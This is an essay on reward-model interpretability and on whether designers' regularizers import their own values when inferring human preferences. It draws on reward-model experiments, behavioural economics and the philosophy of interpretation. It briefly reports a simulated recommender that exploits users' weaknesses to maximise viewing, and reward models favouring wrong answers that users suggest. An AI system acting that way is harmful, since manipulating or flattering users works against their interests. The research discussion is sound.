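*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) examines ten highly ranked open reward models. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or fragment of one) as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The same developer had trained two of the models on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom".

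*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this was a general pattern. The study used a dictionary from psychology of *agency* words, which concern individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and *communion* words, which concern relationships (love, family, friendship). Ten reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, scored these words as answers to 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

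For the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models, which ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, which suggests that the scores reflect more than a general tendency to rate certain words highly. The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. For two bell curves that far apart, a random draw from the higher one is greater than a random draw from the lower one about 61% of the time.

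On average, the ten top-scoring answers included 5 communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama-based ones. The difference is only relative, since the Llama-based models also had more communion words than agency words among these answers.

A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave a less clear result. When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. When the question was about the worst thing, only the difference for care clearly reversed. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity stayed the same, so they may partly reflect how the models score those words in any context.

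Christian and colleagues then looked for the same agency–communion split in the language models themselves by comparing the probabilities that small Gemma and Llama models gave to 82 of the nouns as answers. They found it in both the pretrained models and the versions later trained to follow instructions.

They also reversed the formula for the best policy. If $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are two language models, training $\pi_1$ with the reward

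$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_2(y|x)}{\pi_1(y|x)}+c(x)$$

would turn it into $\pi_2$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. They weighted the log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models, so that tokens neither model would ever write did not dominate. Going from Gemma to Llama, "Freedom" had the highest score of some 85,500 shared tokens, and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of models from the two families, and the gap generally grew with model size.

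### Training on identical data

The ten public reward models differ in size, data and developer, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from Llama, Gemma and, later, Alibaba's Qwen. They used the same comparisons and training settings for every model, with two passes over the data.

With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first 4,000 of 9,578 steps, and then stopped closing. At 16 comparisons per step, the narrowing stopped before either model had seen all the comparisons once. The Gemma-based model's scores rose for agency words such as "choice" and fell for communion words such as "neighbors", while the Llama-based model's scores rose for "families" and fell for "decision".

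| Reward models compared | Number of comparisons | Gap at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 77,000 | Remains |
| Llama and Gemma | About 106,000 | Largely mitigated |
| Qwen and either of the others | About 106,000 | Remains |
| Llama and Gemma, with Yang and colleagues' penalty | More than 630,000 | Marked |

The gap was smaller in runs with more comparisons, while the source of the comparisons made little difference. Every run made two passes over its data, so runs with more comparisons also had more training steps. The experiment therefore does not fully separate the effect of more evidence from the effect of moving further from the starting network. It is also unclear why the gap stopped closing within a single run but was smaller in runs with more data.

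### Which differences more data can remove

As with the priors discussed earlier, more data should reduce the influence of the starting network only where the data are informative. When two networks with different starting points were trained on the same comparisons, they moved towards each other, and with about 100,000 comparisons most of the measured difference had gone. This early narrowing looks like a prior fading as data accumulate.

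The Qwen-based model looks more like a case where the data do not constrain the difference. Its gap from the others did not narrow during training on the 77,000 comparisons, and if anything it widened. Christian and colleagues allow that enough data might still close the gap, which no finite experiment can rule out.

The data might not affect such differences partly because the compared answers rarely differ in the values they express. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, examined two popular preference datasets and found that the chosen and rejected answers mostly took similar stances on contested topics and differed more in style, such as tone and length. More pairs of this kind would mainly show which style people prefer, with little evidence of how they weigh freedom against family. Training language models on these datasets barely changed the stances in their answers.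 Bhatia and colleagues then made pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. Training on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a language model to comparisons without a separate reward model, produced large shifts. This evidence comes from language models, so it supports the explanation for reward models only indirectly.

The penalty in Yang and colleagues' loss may be another cause of the gap in the last row of the table. A prior counts only once, so informative comparisons outweigh it as they accumulate. But both terms in this loss are averages with fixed weights, so the penalty has the same weight relative to the data after 630,000 comparisons as after 6,300. Such a penalty can preserve a difference that the data would otherwise remove. These reward models also had a different mixture of data and a second round of training without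 the penalty, and Christian and colleagues say that isolating the penalty's effect would take more targeted experiments.

### What one-word answers can show

A test that uses one-word answers can check every token in a vocabulary, so it won't miss any high-scoring answer of that length. But people mostly compare full replies, so a single word is an unusual input for a reward model. The test therefore measures the reward function where the comparisons constrain it least and the starting network probably matters most. The result is good evidence that the comparisons did not determine the reward for one-word answers, but the difference could be smaller for ordinary replies.

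A high score for "Freedom" also does not show how a reward model would score two paragraphs of advice to someone deciding whether to move abroad or stay near ageing parents. In their 2025 paper, Christian and colleagues searched for high-scoring sequences of several tokens and found similar patterns, though many of the results were ungrammatical. The 2026 paper infers an effect on chatbots from the top-scoring words, without using the reward models to train a chatbot.

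Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, study a situation closer to ordinary conversation. Someone asks for an opinion of, for example, a cake that deserves two stars out of five, and the language model picks one of eight replies. They model this choice as a softmax over a weighted sum of three goals: conveying the truth, making the listener feel good, and appearing to strike a certain balance between the two. Inferring the weights from the replies is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, with a language model in place of the person.

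Researchers trained Qwen and Llama models on two preference datasets with two methods, which gives eight combinations. The weights the models put on different values changed most in the first quarter of training. The choice of dataset shifted these weights in the expected direction, but the Qwen models still put more weight on conveying the truth than the Llama models did, for every combination of dataset and method.

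This persistence probably has a different source from the one Christian and colleagues studied. Half of the combinations used a reward model, but Qwen and Llama shared the same one, so it cannot explain why the two still differed. The other half used DPO, which has no separate reward model. The difference more likely came from the language models' own starting points. With the shared reward model, the measure of how truthful rather than kind the speaker wants to seem did converge, settling at about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 in all four cases. Under DPO, it rose almost to 1 for Qwen and stayed lower for Llama.

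### Reward models that agree on test data

Developers usually judge a reward model by how often it scores the better of two answers higher. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) reports that the best models reach 94% on the benchmark RewardBench and 84% on its successor. Models with high scores can still disagree on many other comparisons. In a 2025 study by Christian and colleagues, ten models ranked about 7,350 people, things and concepts as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.55, so on average they put about 78% of pairs of answers in the same order. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, while one ranked "Sports bra" first and another ranked the book "Gödel, Escher, Bach" first.

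Some of this disagreement arises even when the base model is the same. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data, on top of one shared Gemma network. The variance of their scores for the same answer averaged more than 4, a typical spread of about 2 points, and constant offsets between the models could not explain all of it. An answer with a 2-point lead over another would be expected to win 88% of comparisons between them.

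Changing the base model can also make a reward model better in one respect and worse in another. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models of the same size from the same training pipeline, one built on Qwen and the other on Llama. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the model otherwise got right, the Qwen-based model favoured the wrong answer 24% of the time and the Llama-based one 31%. But the Llama-based model was better at rewarding confidence only when the answer was correct, with a correlation of 0.35 compared with 0.18 for the Qwen-based one.

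Accuracy also ignores the size of the differences in reward, which matters for training. In one experiment, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) took the true reward function and shrank the differences between answers without changing their order. The resulting reward model was perfectly accurate but trained a worse language model than some less accurate reward models. *RewardBench 2* (2025) concludes that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good results from this kind of training.

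### Values that nobody chose

The values a reward model inherits from its base model may not be those of anyone who built either model. Pretraining teaches a network to predict text, and the agency–communion split was already present at that stage. Nothing in the experiments suggests that Meta wanted a model that favours freedom or that Google wanted one that favours love. A developer who chooses one of these models as a base because it is accurate may not know about the difference.

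Later stages can add values in the same unplanned way. Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned language models on two datasets meant to teach instruction following. In one, 72% of the sampled answers on contested topics were neutral, and in the other, 67% were supportive. The models' answers about immigration shifted accordingly, although neither dataset was designed to teach a view on immigration.

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of a network that differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of training text. They built five reward models from each copy. On held-out comparisons of summaries, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. But when two models from different copies each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time.

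## Whether the choice of regularizer brings in the designer's values

Nobody intended the base network of a reward model to favour freedom or love. But designers do deliberately choose penalties, priors and definitions of a mistake, and their own values may come in with these choices. The argument that they do has five steps:

1. A person's behaviour is compatible with many reward functions.
2. To act on the person's behalf, a machine needs a rule for selecting one of them or for weighing them against each other.
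3. The behaviour does not determine the rule.
4. So the designer who supplies the rule helps to determine what the machine treats as the person's values.
5. So the designer's values enter the result.

The results so far support the first four steps, except that the machine needs no rule when every compatible reward function recommends the same action. Data about other people do not supply the rule either. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, considers an algorithm that has the psychology literature and data on how every human behaves. One of the simplest explanations of this evidence is still that people are always rational and psychology papers are just more behaviour.

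### From shaping the result to importing values

The fifth step does not follow from the fourth. An engineer who reconstructs X-ray scans may assume that neighbouring points in the body usually have similar densities. This assumption shapes every image, but it is a belief about bodies that a surgeon can check.

We can test whether a designer's values affect a machine's behavior through the choice of regularizer by imagining a second designer with the same factual beliefs but different values. If the second designer would have chosen a different regularizer, and the machine would then have acted differently, the first designer's values affected its behavior.

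By this test, a rule can do harm without bringing in anyone's values. Suppose a designer uses the log-policy reward for the swimmer because it is easy to compute. After the electrician crosses the wires on the hoist, a machine that plans with this reward keeps the swimmer out of the water permanently. The designer would have chosen the rule for the same reason whether they loved or hated swimming. The only value judgement behind the choice is that a convenient rule was good enough to act on.

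### Four kinds of selection rule

Selection rules differ in what could justify them:

| Kind of rule | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Changes no decision | Setting one reward to zero to remove a constant shift | Repeat the calculation with another constant |
| Factual belief | The swimmer does not care which button they press | Rewire the buttons and see whether the swimmer's time in the pool changes |
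| Judgement the person shares | Paying more than necessary for the same electricity is a mistake | Ask the person |
| Judgement only the designer holds | A chocolate bar chosen when hungry is a mistake, and an apple chosen after lunch is not | Ask the person, who disagrees |

The last two examples draw on *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016). In some energy markets, competing suppliers sell the same product, but the tariffs are so complicated that customers often fail to pick the cheapest. Hardly anyone would object to a machine that treated this as an error. The snack example comes from an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, who asked workers to choose a snack for delivery a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier, were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack than those who chose after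 lunch, even when the delivery time was the same.

The time of day is a poor reason to want a different snack next week, so the two patterns of choice seem inconsistent. But the inconsistency does not show which choice to correct. A designer who cares about health will say that hunger distorted the workers' judgement, while one who cares more about pleasure could say that people who have just eaten forget how good chocolate tastes when they are hungry.

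The same rule can be of a different kind depending on the decision. Rescaling one person's rewards does not change how they rank their own options, but for the two housemates who share a thermostat, the scale chosen for each person's rewards determines whose comfort counts for more.

A penalty on large rewards is equivalent to a prior under which strong feelings are rare, so it looks like a factual belief. It is one if the designer has evidence about how strongly swimmers feel. But when the designer has no such evidence and needed some penalty to get an answer, any decision that depends on the penalty rests on the designer's judgement alone.

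### Why calling something a mistake is a value judgement

The case that a regularizer brings in the designer's values is strongest where a rule separates values from mistakes, because further observation may not be able to correct the rule. Infante and colleagues describe a method that Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker proposed for choosing on behalf of a client, such as an unconscious patient. The doctor has the patient's answers to a survey about hypothetical treatments, but the answers conflict with *expected utility theory*, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. In this theory, the value of a gamble is the probability-weighted average utility of its outcomes.

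The method fits a more flexible model to the answers, with one part for how the patient distorts probabilities and another for how much more the patient minds losses than gains. The doctor then resets both parts to the values expected utility theory implies and uses the corrected model to choose a treatment.

Suppose the patient minds losing a year of healthy life twice as much as they would enjoy gaining one, and a treatment is equally likely to add three years or take away two. By the patient's own weights, the treatment is worth $0.5\times3-0.5\times2\times2=-0.5$, so the patient would refuse it. After the correction, it is worth $0.5\times3-0.5\times2=0.5$, so the doctor goes ahead. The patient would give the same survey answers whether the extra weight on losses was a bias, which the method corrected, or a real preference for keeping what they have, which the method overrode.

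Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" matters here, but only for part of the inference. If values are psychological facts, as de Font-Reaulx holds, then it is also a fact that the patient gives losses double weight, and inferring it from the survey does not cross the gap. Deciding whether to respect that weight does. De Font-Reaulx leaves a similar question open. If someone values smoking only because they falsely believe that it hardly affects their health, a machine could know about both the desire and the false belief and still have to decide whether to help them smoke.

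As evidence that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by the psychologist Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People also disagree within one culture, as in the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles. The statistician Leonard Savage laid out the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets:

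| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | 0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | 0 |
| Gamble 4 | 0 | $2,500,000 | 0 |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2 but gamble 4 to gamble 3, which violates expected utility theory. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under gambles 1 and 2, and the same under gambles 3 and 4, so under the theory they should not affect either choice. On the remaining tickets, gamble 1 pays the same as gamble 3, and gamble 2 the same as gamble 4. Savage had made these choices himself, and used this layout to persuade himself that preferring gamble 4 had been an error. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people such problems in 1974, the participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

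A designer who accepts the theory has to overrule one of the two choices, but the theory does not determine which. The machine would treat the person as cautious if the designer overruled the preference for gamble 4, and as bolder if the designer overruled the preference for gamble 1, so it would invest the person's savings differently in each case. A designer who rejects the theory can keep both choices.

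Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that any division of behaviour into values and mistakes contains information about whoever made it, including their culture, their personality and even how someone presented the issue to them. That alone does not make the division wrong. A doctor's diagnosis can reflect where they trained, but tests on the patient can still confirm it. The worry is more serious for the Allais choices and the weight on losses, because it is unclear what further fact about the person would show that the designer had mistaken a value for an error, or an error for a value.

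Designers cannot avoid the problem by refusing to call any behavior a mistake. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) simulate a service that recommends one of 1,000 new videos each day. Users are more likely to finish a video if it suits their tastes or if its tricks, such as cliffhangers, exploit their weaknesses. With information about both, a service that maximizes viewing gets users to finish about 77% of its videos, but their average reward is −2.4, where 0 is the reward for doing something else. A service that picks the video each user would like best gets only about 46% finished, but the average reward is about 3.

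A designer who counts every finished video as a preference would judge the first service better. The simulation illustrates the harm that assumption can do, but it does not help identify tricks in real videos, because Gorman and Armstrong decided in advance which features were tricks.

### How economists separate preferences from errors

Economists face the same problem when they judge policies by the preferences of people who choose inconsistently. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others received the mug and could sell it. The first group valued the mug at a median of $3.12, and the second at $7.12. Suppose one person would give both answers, and a machine has to decide whether to accept $5 for their mug.

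Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, would leave this case undecided. They rank one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. The mug ranks above $3, and $8 ranks above the mug, but the mug and $5 have no ranking. They describe this as the most discerning criterion that never overrules a choice. Similarly, a cautious machine would act only where conflicting reward functions agree.

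Bernheim and Rangel would settle more cases by discarding choices that people made without properly understanding their options. For example, if someone chose differently when part of the information was in writing, but the room was dark, that choice should not count. Similarly, American visitors to Britain sometimes step in front of cars because they look left when the traffic comes from the right, and nobody infers that they wanted to be hit. Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a choice that was made under suspect conditions like these and conflicts with choices made under better ones.

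This definition makes part of the problem factual, since an eye test or a question about the traffic could settle whether the person understood the options. Someone still has to decide which circumstances are irrelevant to a person's welfare. For example, an analyst could treat the time of a choice as irrelevant, or could treat a snack chosen at noon and the same snack chosen at five as different options. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts will draw this line in different places, and argue that their framework at least shows where a disagreement comes from.

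Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin are more willing to correct people. According to Infante and colleagues, Kőszegi and Rabin infer people's beliefs from their bets, assuming that people prefer more money to less, and compare these beliefs with actual frequencies. Suppose a fair coin has landed heads three times, and someone will pay up to 70 cents for a ticket worth €1 if the next toss lands tails. Using this method, Kőszegi and Rabin would infer that the person puts the chance of tails at 70%, count this as a mistake, and work out what the person would choose if they believed it was 50%.

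But the same price fits someone who knows the odds and enjoys betting on tails. As Bernheim and Rangel note, Kőszegi and Rabin themselves argue that choices alone cannot identify preferences. The method therefore relies on the assumption about money, which most gamblers would probably accept about themselves. Bernheim's survey, *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2009), finds serious conceptual difficulties in attempts to recover hidden objectives from incoherent choices.

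Infante and colleagues doubt that there is always a hidden preference to recover. They argue that the usual approach pictures each person as an inner rational agent trapped in a psychological shell, and that nobody has explained how this agent reasons. To test the idea, they imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit depending on which is more prominent on a cafeteria counter, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and perfect self-control.

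SuperReasoner knows exactly how much the cake would please him and how much the fruit would benefit his health, but he may still not know how to weigh pleasure against health. If his reasons leave the question open, he can take whatever is at the front, as Joe does, without breaking any rule of sound reasoning. If rationality required him to rank every pair of options, he would have to invent a ranking, and it would be a stretch to say that Joe had held it all along. An essay published by the LSE similarly argues that desires for health and tastiness are vague, so a person may trade them off differently on different days without making a mistake.

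*The econ within or the econ above* defends correcting people's preferences without assuming that an inner agent already holds the corrected ones. It appeals to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than to how the person reasons. On this view, an economist can simply ask which preferences would be coherent. But the Allais choices can be made coherent in two ways, so requiring coherence does not select one set of preferences.

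The two sides disagree less about tariffs and dark rooms, where a fact about prices or eyesight identifies the error. If Infante and colleagues are right about the cake, a regularizer that ranks it against the fruit must get that ranking from somewhere other than Joe, and a designer's opinion about health is an obvious source.

### Assumptions that people already share

People routinely infer one another's values, despite the impossibility proofs about unknown planners, because they share many assumptions. In Gorman and Armstrong's example, someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry. De Font-Reaulx describes Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. Almost anyone would infer that she wants to avoid the flu, not that she enjoys injections. If a designer builds in only assumptions of this kind, those assumptions are Miriam's as much as the designer's.

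Armstrong describes an optimistic scenario in which designers label very few examples, such as a case of anchoring as a bias, and these help the machine make sense of everything people have written about preferences and mistakes. In the pessimistic scenario, a few labels are not enough because biases and preferences are not separate in the brain. Moral feelings about purity, for instance, reuse part of the emotion of disgust. Armstrong also argues that anchoring is formally closer to a taste than to many other biases.

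Written sources may not help in that case, because understanding them requires some of the same assumptions. Armstrong quotes a claim attributed to Herodotus that civil strife is as much worse than war as war is worse than peace. Before treating it as evidence of what people want, a reader has to consider whether it is genuine, whether the writer was exaggerating, and how war has changed since.

Shared assumptions answer the import argument well in cases like Miriam's, but less well for the Allais paradox or the mug, where people disagree. Designers may also fail to notice where the agreement ends. Gorman and Armstrong point out that programmers can build in value judgements without realizing it when they correct "obvious errors" or label data. The people whose behaviour the machine observes may not share a small team's view of what is obvious.

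### The principle of charity

Another reply comes from the philosophy of interpretation. In the 1970s Donald Davidson argued that we can make sense of someone's words and actions only by assuming that most of their beliefs are true and consistent. If no such interpretation works, he held, we have no reason to think they have beliefs at all. David Lewis asked how someone with a complete physical description of a man could work out what the man believes and wants. One of Lewis's principles was to find beliefs and desires that give the man good reasons for what he does.

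On this view, some rationality is part of what it means to have values. No one could then reliably do whatever they most hate, because nothing would make it true that they hated it, so the designer does not have to rule this case out. This *principle of charity* gives a good reason to reject the negated reward function, which fits behaviour just as well as the original and is almost as simple. The designer can therefore reject it by applying the concept of a value, without bringing in their own values.

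However, charity requires only that people be mostly rational. A mostly rational person could hold either valuation of the mug and resolve the Allais choices either way. Lewis also held that an interpreter should attribute to the person being interpreted the desires that person ought to have, which in practice are the desires the interpreter has or would have had in their place. He admitted that this relies on the interpreter's opinion, and asked whether anyone would rather go by an opinion they did not hold.

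Charity about desires, used as a regularizer, penalizes distance from the designer's own values. Suppose two designers, like the swimmer, choose the pool 80% of the time, one because she likes being in the water and the other because he loves diving in and hates climbing out. Each looks for the reward function closest to their own that fits the swimmer's behaviour. Each designer's own reward function fits perfectly, so each concludes that the swimmer shares it. The first designer's machine would keep the swimmer in the water permanently, and the second's would install the net that returns the swimmer to the side after every dive. Charity about desires can therefore import the designer's values in full, although charity about rationality does rule out some absurd interpretations.

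### Letting the person identify their mistakes

The designer could instead let the person decide what counts as a mistake. A visitor to London who looks left and is nearly hit by a bus will readily say that looking left was a mistake. Gorman and Armstrong mention more general views of this kind, such as that moral values should outweigh tastes, or that a machine should disregard one's unconscious prejudices. If the rule comes from the person, a designer with different values would end up with the same rule.

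A comment under Armstrong's post suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. People often discount the future more steeply in their actions than in their stated preferences, and the commenter proposes attributing such differences to bias. But this comparison cannot detect a bias that affects actions and approval equally. Where the two differ, someone still has to decide which is closer to what the person values. It may not be approval, since people may approve of saving merely because it sounds responsible.

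People's self-assessments also depend on how someone asks for them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions changes what people report about their own values, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. Infante and colleagues write that people judging their satisfaction with life give extra weight to whatever has their attention at the time. A designer who writes the questions can therefore influence the answers without intending to.

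A further difficulty with asking people which of their choices should count is that it leads to a regress. Ferreira, in *Which choices merit deference*, describes Norah, who chooses an apple a week in advance but a chocolate bar when the time comes. Suppose we ask her beforehand which choice the machine should respect. Bernheim and Rangel object that she would be answering in advance, just as when she chose the apple, so her answer cannot settle whether she judges better in advance. We could ask her which of her answers should count, but the same question would arise about each new answer.

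Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, give the person's own view a more modest role. They propose that a choice should guide others only if the person knew about any irrelevant influences on it. Before treating Norah's chocolate bar as a mistake, a machine could tell her how hunger affects such choices and let her choose again. Knowing about an influence is not always enough, since an addict may understand it fully and still be unable to resist.

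The variation in people's answers weakens this reply but doesn't defeat it, because the designer can measure the variation. If Norah gives the same verdict before and after lunch, regardless of which option the question mentions first, the designer's choice of wording probably matters little. If her verdict changes each time, she may have no settled view, and the designer's choice of wording determines her answer.

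### Checks on a selection rule

A designer can first vary the regularizer to see which decisions change. For the unconscious patient, this means calculating the best treatment with and without the correction for losses. If both calculations recommend the same treatment, the doctor does not have to settle whether minding losses more than equal gains is a bias. If they differ, the doctor knows to ask the patient's family about that question.

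This check can prove that a decision depends on the rule, but not which rule is right. As with the choice of anchor, even if a few rules lead to the same decision, another might not. The five rules for the rewired hoist all assume that the swimmer is noisily rational, so even if they had all led to the same decision, the swimmer could still have been making a systematic mistake.

The designer can also publish the assumptions behind the rule. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev argue that economists should likewise state which values they rely on when they infer welfare from inconsistent choices. Others can then find assumptions they reject and repeat the analysis without them. Publication works best when it describes the consequences of the assumptions, since many users would have an opinion about a machine that ignores whatever they choose when hungry, though few could object to "a squared penalty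 with a weight of 0.01".

A published list of assumptions does not show that they are true or that the list is complete. Gorman and Armstrong think that a full list would be too complex to write by hand, and that people are often unaware of making such assumptions. Outsiders who test the system on cases where cultures or individuals disagree may find assumptions that the designers missed.

Finally, the people affected can choose the rule themselves. The designer could show them decisions on which the candidate rules differ, word each decision in several ways, and adopt a rule only if their preference for it is stable across wordings. This gives the rule an authority that the designer's opinion lacks, but people can agree on a rule that leads to wrong inferences about what they want. The designer still influences the result by deciding which rules to offer. If the machine serves people who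 disagree, they also need a voting rule, and the outcome can depend on which one they use.

Some people cannot take part in such a choice. Bernheim and Rangel mention young children and people with dementia, whose choices may nearly all be suspect. They suggest using the choices of otherwise similar people whose decision-making is sound. Somebody then has to decide which similarities matter, and the child or person with dementia may be unable to object.
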